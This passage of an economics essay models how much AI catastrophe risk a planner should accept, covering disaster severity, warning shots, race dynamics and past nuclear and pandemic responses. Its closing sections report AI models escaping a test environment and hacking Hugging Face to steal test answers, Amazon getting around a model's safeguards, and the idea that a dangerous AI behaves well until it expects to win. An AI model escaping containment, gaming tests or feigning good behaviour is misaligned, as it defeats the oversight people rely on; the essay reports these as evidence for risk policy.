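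These are modest changes for such a large economic loss. If nobody died, the planner would accept up to a 40% chance that consumption halved permanently and growth returned to 2%. If AI growth continued, she would accept the halving as a certainty, because welfare of 333 is still better than 325. If that seems reckless, the utility function is probably the part to question, because in this calibration being alive is worth so much more than being rich that even severe impoverishment counts for little.

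The function has the opposite problem when survivors become extremely poor. If growth returns to 2%, losing more than about 93% of consumption gives a survivor's whole future negative value, so the planner ranks the disaster as worse than extinction. A single year's utility turns negative at a loss of 86%, but later growth offsets some bad early years. As before, a modeller can avoid this by capping a survivor's loss, here at L = 100%.

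### Which way other assumptions push

Other assumptions can move the cutoffs much further. Each row below changes one part of the main case, in which a fifth of catastrophes kill everyone, the rest kill a quarter of the population, and survivors keep the growth from AI. The first column of figures shows the cutoff if extinction is the only possible catastrophe.

| Assumption | Effect on tolerance | Extinction-only cutoff | Cutoff for any catastrophe | Extinction risk within it |
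|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | | 4.9% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| Population regrows, closing 2% of the gap a year | Raises | 4.9% | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| Future people count for more: effective discount rate of 0.1% instead of 2% | Lowers | 0.54% | 1.3% | 0.27% |
| Aversion to everyone dying together: extinction counts double | Lowers | 2.4% | 8.1% | 1.6% |
| Fat-tailed consumption loss for survivors | Lowers | 4.9% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
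| Background risk of economic disasters | Raises | 7.1% | 17.8% | 3.6% |
| AI halves ordinary mortality | Raises | 29.0% | 72.6% | 14.5% |

Regrowth helps because it makes the smaller disasters partly temporary. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, explain why extinction is different. In their model, a selfish person discounts the future at her own death rate plus the rate of extinction. Someone who cares about her family line subtracts the birth rate, because descendants will replace her. If the birth and death rates are equal, only the extinction rate is left. Their model doesn't include disasters that kill only part of humanity, but the same reasoning suggests that such a disaster would matter less if it killed a quarter of every family line than if it wiped out a quarter of all family lines.

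Regrowth makes a disaster less bad and survivors' losses make it worse, and with these numbers the two effects nearly cancel. A disaster that kills 25% of people, halves survivors' consumption and ends the AI boom is 23% as bad as extinction if the population gap closes at 2% a year. The cutoff for any catastrophe is 12.8%, close to its starting value. Expected deaths can therefore be a good guide even when the assumptions that justify using them are wrong, but only when the errors happen to offset each other.

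In the row for future people, the extinction-only cutoff drops from 4.9% to 0.54%, because a patient planner has more to lose from extinction and, for γ = 2, gains little extra from faster growth. If the population also regrows at 2% a year, smaller disasters matter little to her. The cutoff for any catastrophe is then 2.6%, of which 0.52 percentage points are extinction risk, so counting smaller disasters barely changes the extinction risk she accepts.

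With log utility (γ = 1), patience can raise the tolerated risk of extinction, because the benefits of faster growth never level off. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, with AI growth of 30%, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the tolerated risk of immediate extinction from 45% to 88% when γ is 1, but lowers it from about 0.0012% to 0.0002% when γ is 2. The paper's text states that more patient societies tolerate more risk, but its table shows this consistently only for the lower values of γ.

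In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh gives a reason to take low discount rates seriously. Discounting lives at 5% a year would make Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

#### Aversion to dying together

Doubling the weight on extinction, as the table does, makes the planner more cautious, as Jones expected. But a planner could express the same attitude by leaving extinction's weight unchanged and reducing the weight on smaller disasters. If harm is the square of the share killed, losing a quarter of humanity is a sixteenth as bad as extinction, and the cutoff for any catastrophe rises to 19.5%. Whether tolerance for risk rises or falls depends on whether the planner thinks existing models give extinction too little weight or smaller disasters too much.

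*The Economics of p(doom)* also suggests that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths, and it accounts for this extra aversion by allowing it to raise the discount rate. That doesn't work for a one-time risk, because a higher discount rate reduces the value placed on the future that extinction would destroy. In the paper's results for γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, raising the rate from 1% to 3% increases the tolerated risk from 0.22% to 0.28%, even though greater aversion to extinction should lower it.

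The blogger harsimony instead makes the planner risk-averse about population size. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare accepts a 52% extinction risk. Valuing the logarithm of the population reduces this to 36%, and a more risk-averse function reduces it to 8%.

The 36% is hard to interpret, though, because harsimony sets today's population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, which is also the value the model gives to extinction, so the planner treats keeping the population at its present size as no better than losing everyone. Adding a constant to a utility function normally doesn't change which choice is best, but it can when the value of extinction is fixed at zero.

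#### Fat tails and background risk

For the fat-tailed row, suppose a survivor is equally likely to lose any share of her consumption, from none to all, and growth returns to 2%. The average loss is still half. But with γ = 2, the small chance of near-total loss makes the expected harm infinite, so the planner rejects AI however unlikely the disaster is. The table's 7.7% cutoff assumes that nobody's consumption falls below 1% of its previous level. If the floor is 7%, the level at which a survivor's future is worth nothing, the cutoff is 8.9%. If every survivor loses exactly half, which is the same average loss, the cutoff is 10.3%.

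Background risk raises tolerance in the table because it makes AI's growth more valuable. In that row, other disasters cut consumption by a third once every 50 years on average, with or without AI. People then expect to be poorer, so a technology that makes them richer is worth more to them. This is consistent with Martin and Pindyck's finding that background risk raises what society would pay to prevent a catastrophe, because they study prevention with growth held fixed, while the planner here is deciding whether to accept growth and danger together.

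A background risk of extinction also raises tolerance for AI risk, since it makes any future less certain. The effect is small for plausible background risks. A 0.1% annual chance of extinction from other causes raises the extinction-only cutoff from 4.9% to 5.0%. Growiec and Prettner describe a related paradox, in which people who think extinction is more likely discount the future more heavily and so have less reason to invest in preventing it.

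That danger would matter far more if AI could remove it. The cutoff would then be 9.6%, because the planner would be trading one risk of extinction for another. Someone who expects AI to prevent pandemics or nuclear war therefore has a much stronger argument for using it than someone who only thinks the world is already dangerous.

#### Longer lives

Halving mortality has the largest effect in the table. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He takes a "person-affecting" view, here meaning one that considers the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

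The table's 72.6% cutoff assumes that people who survive an AI disaster still get the longer lives. If the disaster returns them to ordinary mortality and 2% growth, each survivor loses 29% of the welfare she would have had, even if her consumption doesn't fall at first. The cutoff for the risk of any catastrophe then drops to 50.6%, including a 10.1% risk of extinction. That is still very high, but survivors' losses grow with the benefits AI would have brought.

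### Lower and higher risk aversion

The value of γ changes every cutoff. The table below repeats the main case with and without losses for survivors. In the version with losses, survivors' consumption halves and growth returns to 2%. The figures in brackets are the extinction risk included in each cutoff.

| γ | Extinction only | Any catastrophe, survivors keep AI growth | Any catastrophe, survivors lose |
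|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 87.6% (17.5%) | 54.0% (10.8%) |
| 2 | 4.9% | 12.2% (2.4%) | 10.3% (2.1%) |
| 3 | 1.9% | 4.7% (0.9%) | 4.1% (0.8%) |

When survivors keep AI growth, the average catastrophe is 40% as bad as extinction for every γ, so the cutoff for any catastrophe is two and a half times the extinction-only cutoff.

Survivors' losses matter most when risk aversion, γ, is close to 1, even though a low γ means that people mind being poor less. This is because the planner then values the AI boom very highly. Losing the boom lowers each survivor's welfare by 35%, and halving her consumption lowers it by only another six percentage points. When γ is 3, the halving matters more, lowering welfare by 7.7%, compared with 1.9% for losing the boom.

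The loss of consumption at which an impoverished survivor ranks below the dead also depends on γ. With growth back at 2%, that loss is about 84% for γ = 3 and 99.9% for γ = 1.01. The problem of survivors who seem better off dead is therefore worse at the same values of γ that make the planner cautious about AI.

Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ above 1, but they suggest in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a lower value could be partly realistic, because a few political leaders or heads of AI companies may choose for everyone, and they may be unusually willing to take risks. The first row would then describe what such people might accept, without showing that everyone else should accept it.

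### Can one probability stand for every catastrophe?

An economist who uses only an extinction term has a good defence in the simplest version of this model, because she can read δ as expected deaths instead of the probability of extinction. The formula and the 4.9% cutoff stay the same, and she needs no extra outcomes. This defence works even though the event she models will probably never happen in that form.

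But she must then put the right number into it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, which is below the 4.9% cutoff. Adding the smaller catastrophes in the same forecasts brings expected deaths to somewhere between 5.3% and 8%, depending on their assumed sizes, which is above it. A planner who believed the experts would therefore use AI if she counted only extinction and reject it if she counted all the deaths. For superforecasters, expected deaths are about 1%, so she would use AI either way. (The comparison is rough, because the forecasts cover many decades and Jones's model has all the deaths happen at once.)

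The defence fails when two disasters with the same expected deaths do different amounts of harm. For example, one risk might be a 4% chance of extinction, and another a 16% chance that a quarter of humanity dies, survivors' consumption halves and the AI boom ends. Expected deaths are 4% of the population in both cases, but the second risk lowers expected welfare by 5.5%, so the planner accepts the first and rejects the second. She would strongly prefer the second if the discount rate were low, the population regrew and survivors lost nothing.

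Expected deaths also don't count disasters that kill nobody. A 50% chance of AI permanently halving everyone's consumption, with 2% growth afterward, would fail the planner's test even though expected deaths are zero.

The economist could go further and define δ as the expected share of welfare lost, including survivors' losses and any extra weight on extinction. That single number would give the right decision in all these cases, but to calculate it she would need the severity distribution and the ethical assumptions that she used the extinction term to avoid.

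### Using AI and making it safer

A high cutoff doesn't justify spending little to reduce AI risk, because a cutoff shows whether AI is worth having at a given level of risk, not how much society should spend to lower it.

If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and the severities are those in the main case, expected deaths are 4%, so AI passes the test. The margin is small, with expected welfare at 328 with AI and 325 without it. Halving the risk would raise welfare with AI to 334.8, a gain more than twice as large as the gain from having AI at all.

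If catastrophes are milder on average, the cutoff for an acceptable probability is higher, because it is inversely proportional to average severity. Removing each percentage point of risk is also worth less, because the value of prevention is proportional to average severity. At $10 million per life, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to each American. The same reduction in the chance of the average catastrophe in the main case is worth $40,000, or $47,000 if survivors also become poorer and lose the AI boom.

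Adding smaller disasters to a fixed extinction risk strengthens the case for safety spending, as long as the spending also prevents those disasters. In Jones's paper on mitigation, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP a year. The increase would be the same if the extra percentage point of expected deaths came from disasters that left survivors no worse off. But if the average catastrophe in a 1% risk estimate killed half of humanity rather than everyone, optimal spending would fall to 8.3%.

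The direction of these changes is reliable, but the levels in the March 2025 draft look much too high. Spending 15.8% of average consumption for ten years would cost each American about $88,000. In the draft's baseline, that spending lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to treat the ten-year period as a single year when comparing its cost with the value of a life, which is measured in years of consumption.

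Charging the cost for all ten years reduces the best amount to spend in the baseline case to zero, because the first dollar spent on safety would buy only about 42 cents' worth of expected life. Some spending would be worthwhile again if the stakes tripled, as they do when Jones includes future generations, or if safety measures were sufficiently effective or the risk were higher. Counting smaller catastrophes could therefore determine whether society should spend anything. If they added twice as many expected deaths as extinction, and the same spending reduced both in the same proportion, they would triple the stakes even without counting future generations.

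The two decisions also affect each other, because the cutoff applies to the risk that remains after society has spent money on safety. A 15% chance of the main-case catastrophe is too high for the planner to accept. If safety measures that take up less than 1% of welfare could cut it to 10%, she should adopt them and use AI.

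## Would a smaller AI disaster make society stop in time?

In Jones's one-time-risk model, society decides about AI once, which makes sense if extinction is the only possible disaster. But survivors of a smaller disaster learn from it and can still change course. Researchers call such a disaster a warning shot if it reveals something about the risk of a worse one. If warning shots work, a model that counts smaller disasters only as extra deaths leaves out a way they could prevent extinction.

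### Learning from disasters and from quiet years

Suppose there is an even chance that AI is dangerous. Today's limited version can cause small disasters but can't kill everyone. These disasters arrive at a rate of 10% a year if AI is dangerous and 1% a year if it isn't. Each year, society can give up AI, keep the limited version and watch, or scale up permanently. Scaling up a dangerous AI has a 12% chance of killing everyone, while scaling up a safe one kills nobody.

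Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how much people should learn. A small disaster is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous, so it multiplies the odds of danger by ten. A year without one multiplies them by e^(−0.1)/e^(−0.01), or about 0.91. Starting from even odds, the odds of danger after n small disasters in t years are

10^n × e^(−0.09t)

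| What people have seen | Probability that AI is dangerous | Extinction risk from scaling up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 6% |
| Ten years without a disaster | 29% | 3.5% |
| A disaster soon after the start | 91% | 10.9% |
| Ten quiet years, then a disaster | 80% | 9.6% |

With γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. She would reject AI if she had to decide at the start, but would scale it up after ten years without a disaster. She would not scale it up after a disaster, and it would take about 26 years without another one to cancel the effect of the first.

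### What the chance to stop is worth

Suppose society runs a limited version of AI for ten years, scales up if nothing happens, and gives up AI at the first disaster. For simplicity, assume that the limited version brings no growth and that the welfare figures don't change during those years. As before, giving up AI is worth 325 per person and surviving with it is worth 341.7. There is a 64% chance of ten years without a disaster, after which scaling up is worth 329.8 on average. Expected welfare is 328.1, compared with 325 for giving up AI at once, and the total risk of extinction is 2.2%.

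Economists call this gain option value, because it comes from keeping a choice open. After just over four quiet years, the risk falls to 4.9% and the planner could scale up, but she would be no better off than if she gave up AI. If she discounts the gain at 2% a year, the best time to scale up is after about 20 quiet years.

The gain depends on society stopping after a disaster. Scaling up instead carries an average extinction risk of 10.4%, which reduces welfare to 306. If society would stop after fewer than about 56% of disasters, it would do better to give up AI at the start.

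The deaths caused by a warning disaster also have to be weighed against its benefits. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a forum post, objects to hoping for disasters that would make the case for AI safety, because safety work is meant to prevent disasters. In the example, there is a 36% chance of a warning, and about one warning in eight is a false alarm from a safe AI. If the warning kills more than 2.6% of humanity, or about 200 million people, the deaths outweigh the benefit of being warned. If it kills 1%, the trial is worthwhile only if society stops at least 73% of the time.

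Learning can also fail if the worst outcome comes first. If just 3% of first disasters from dangerous AI killed everyone, the whole gain from learning would disappear.

Quiet years could also be misleading if, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, a dangerous AI behaves well until it expects to win. Suppose dangerous and safe AIs both cause small disasters at a rate of 1% a year. Ten quiet years then wouldn't help tell them apart, and the risk from scaling up would still be 6%. A planner who believed the original figures would think the risk was 3.5% and go ahead. She would lose slightly more than she had expected to gain, so the false reassurance would leave her worse off than having no evidence.

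Small and large disasters may also have different causes. Suppose small disasters reveal only whether AI is easy to misuse. Suppose also that AI has a 60% chance of being deadly at full scale if it is easy to misuse, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Ten years without a small disaster then lower the probability of deadly AI only from 50% to 46%. That leaves an extinction risk of 5.5%, so the planner rejects AI whatever she sees, and watching for small disasters has no value.

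### Does society learn by waiting or by using AI?

In the example, people learn only while they use the limited version. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume that time alone reveals whether AI is dangerous, however many sectors use it. They argue that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without wide adoption. If μ is the probability that a disaster will eventually come, and λ is its yearly arrival rate if it is coming, then before it strikes

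dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability that AI can cause a disaster (μ) starts at 20%, and the yearly rate of disaster if it can (λ) is 5%. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 it falls to 3%. Because some sectors can't switch back after a disaster, it is best in the model to adopt AI slowly at first and faster once people are fairly sure that it is safe. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too soon. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use or temporarily banning it in the sectors where it could do most harm. They also note that faster adoption could be best if other rules prevented misuse.

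The economist Joshua Gans changes the assumption about learning. In the two-period model of Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the more widely people use AI, the more likely they are to discover any harm. Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, and δ the weight on the second period. If society can reverse its decision, it should adopt AI fully as long as the probability of harm is below

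(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

The paper's formula has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus. With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, this cutoff is 49%, compared with 33% if there were nothing to learn. Using AI is worth a short-term expected loss because society learns from it.

If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning from use leads optimists to adopt less at first and pessimists to adopt more. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 30% reduces first-period adoption from 100% to 59%. One who puts it at 36% raises adoption from zero to 44%, because some use now could justify full use later. If laboratory tests could reveal the harm instead, neither planner would have a reason to adopt AI in order to learn.

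Gans mainly considers harms such as misinformation and job losses. His argument for faster adoption is much weaker for extinction, because society can't reverse it. But the argument still supports using limited systems if they reveal dangers that tests miss.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a regulator doesn't know exactly what an AI firm knows, or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. They find that the best protection against the worst case is a limit on how fast the firm can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Because the technology is irreversible, bad news is useful only if it comes before the firm has scaled up. But someone has to enforce the limit, which is harder when firms or countries are racing.

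### Rivals who can't afford to wait

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that a warning shot alone won't stop such a race. In its model, the first of two rivals to deploy AI pays a cost I and, with probability π, gets a safe AI worth V. Otherwise both suffer a loss D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower suffers the same catastrophe as the leader, so D cancels when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, where V is the prize. Suppose I is 10, π is 50% and D is 100. Each rival is willing to deploy once the prize exceeds 20, while a planner who counted both rivals' losses would wait until it exceeded 220. If a disaster convinces everyone that D is 200, the planner's threshold rises to 420 but the rivals' stays at 20.

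A warning can even speed up the race. If each rival thinks its own AI has a 55% chance of being safe and the other's has only a 50% chance, doubling D lowers the threshold from about 9 to zero. Each then wants to go first partly to protect the world from the other's AI.

But the paper considers only a warning that makes catastrophe look *larger*. In the learning example, a disaster makes catastrophe look more *likely*, which means a lower π. If π falls from 50% to 25%, the rivals wait until the prize exceeds 40. So this kind of warning slows the race somewhat, though the planner's threshold would be 640.

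The result also assumes that if one rival holds back, the other will deploy. Changing the payoffs would reverse the result. A government could make the leader post a bond, which it would forfeit if it deployed AI without an independent safety certificate. In the example, either a bond of 200 or a guarantee that the follower gets 45% of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy too early. Nobody could post a bond worth twice the cost of global ruin, as the paper notes, but a smaller one would still help.

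In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that rivals may stop without such payments if they can see each other stop. In their model, firms keep the profits from the AI they have already built, and only further development adds risk. If another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 8% but carry a 5% chance of a disaster that ends all profits, each firm would continue. If the firms learned from a warning that the chance was really 10%, each would want to stop as long as the other did.

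In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two competitors stop if they trust each other and each can immediately see the other stop. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, and if trust is low enough, they always do. The model treats the risk as known, so including a warning that changes the risk would extend it. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

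### What earlier disasters changed

Nuclear accidents show that a disaster can prompt society to take precautions against worse ones. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies set up an institute to inspect their plants. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had agreed on a treaty that requires countries to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders.

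Chernobyl fits the conditions for international action in *When have warning shots led to international ...*: a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a ready solution. Reporting accidents also required little sacrifice, unlike giving up a military advantage. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led within a year to a hotline and a ban on all but underground nuclear tests, yet the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s.

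A strong response to a disaster isn't always a good one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its remaining nuclear reactors. It shut the last of them in 2023 while still burning coal, whose pollution kills people.

Covid-19 is a more discouraging case. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a forum post, puts the death toll at 15 to 35 million, or roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of humanity. It argues that society has since done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic, although it could stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater and filter indoor air.

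A pandemic created with AI's help might teach people even less about AI. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and proving that a chatbot had helped would be harder still. Governments might be too busy with the sick to regulate AI, while companies kept developing it. Governments might also want more AI to help find a vaccine. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar reaction on the website for If Anyone Builds It, where AI companies respond to a terrorist's bioweapon by asking to rush ahead with AI for pandemic defence.

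### The cyberattacks of 2026

The attacks of autumn 2026 came after plenty of warning. In June, an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI capable of overwhelming government and business defences was months away (Regan, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, 2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test.

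Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that safety researchers called the incident a wake-up call and a Texas congressman demanded mandatory testing. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face asked for more regulation. American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because its requests looked too much like hacking, so it used a Chinese model instead. Its chief executive concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions.

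Much of the later response also focused on defence. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, called for using AI to protect critical services (Coker, 2026, *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*). In September, after a series of hacks by AI agents, President Trump defended his hands-off policy by pointing to competition with China (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*), as the race model would predict.

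Others wanted more caution. The British government announced new protections in October (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Two US senators, a Democrat and a Republican, wrote a letter urging federal agencies to set safety standards and test models more rigorously, including for attempts to escape test environments (Johnson, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026). In November the same senators asked for a national effort to build AI defences, citing intrusions in Japan among other incidents (Greig and Smalley, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*, 2026).

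Better defences may be the right answer to hacking. Security experts quoted by Johnson in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) argue that established controls can largely contain the threat. But surviving attacks by criminals is weak evidence about whether people could control a far more capable AI. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence, because nobody had told the models to attack the company. If governments treat both kinds of attack as ordinary security problems, they could become complacent about the larger danger of losing control of such an AI.

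People who already expected the attacks also had less to learn from them. Even a much worse disaster might not change many minds. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, another forum post, cites a study of how sceptics would react to AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage. Their estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.10% to 0.25%. That multiplies the odds by 2.5, compared with ten in the example above. Even a tenfold increase would raise their estimate to only about 1%. The sceptics may also have expected the public to react so strongly that the remaining risk would be low.

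Politicians might not need a disaster to act. *Warning shots*, an essay on AI policy, argues that they could usually wait for a disaster before acting on other technologies, but would act sooner on AI if they understood that the first disaster could kill everyone. Events before the Hugging Face attack give this some support. Kahn and Forlini report that American policy began to shift in April, when Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at hacking. In June, the government temporarily put export controls on Mythos and its public version after Amazon found a way around the public version's safeguards. It lifted them two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened those safeguards. The controls were brief and the testing scheme that Trump ordered that month was voluntary, but the warning came from a test, so nobody had to die for the government to act.
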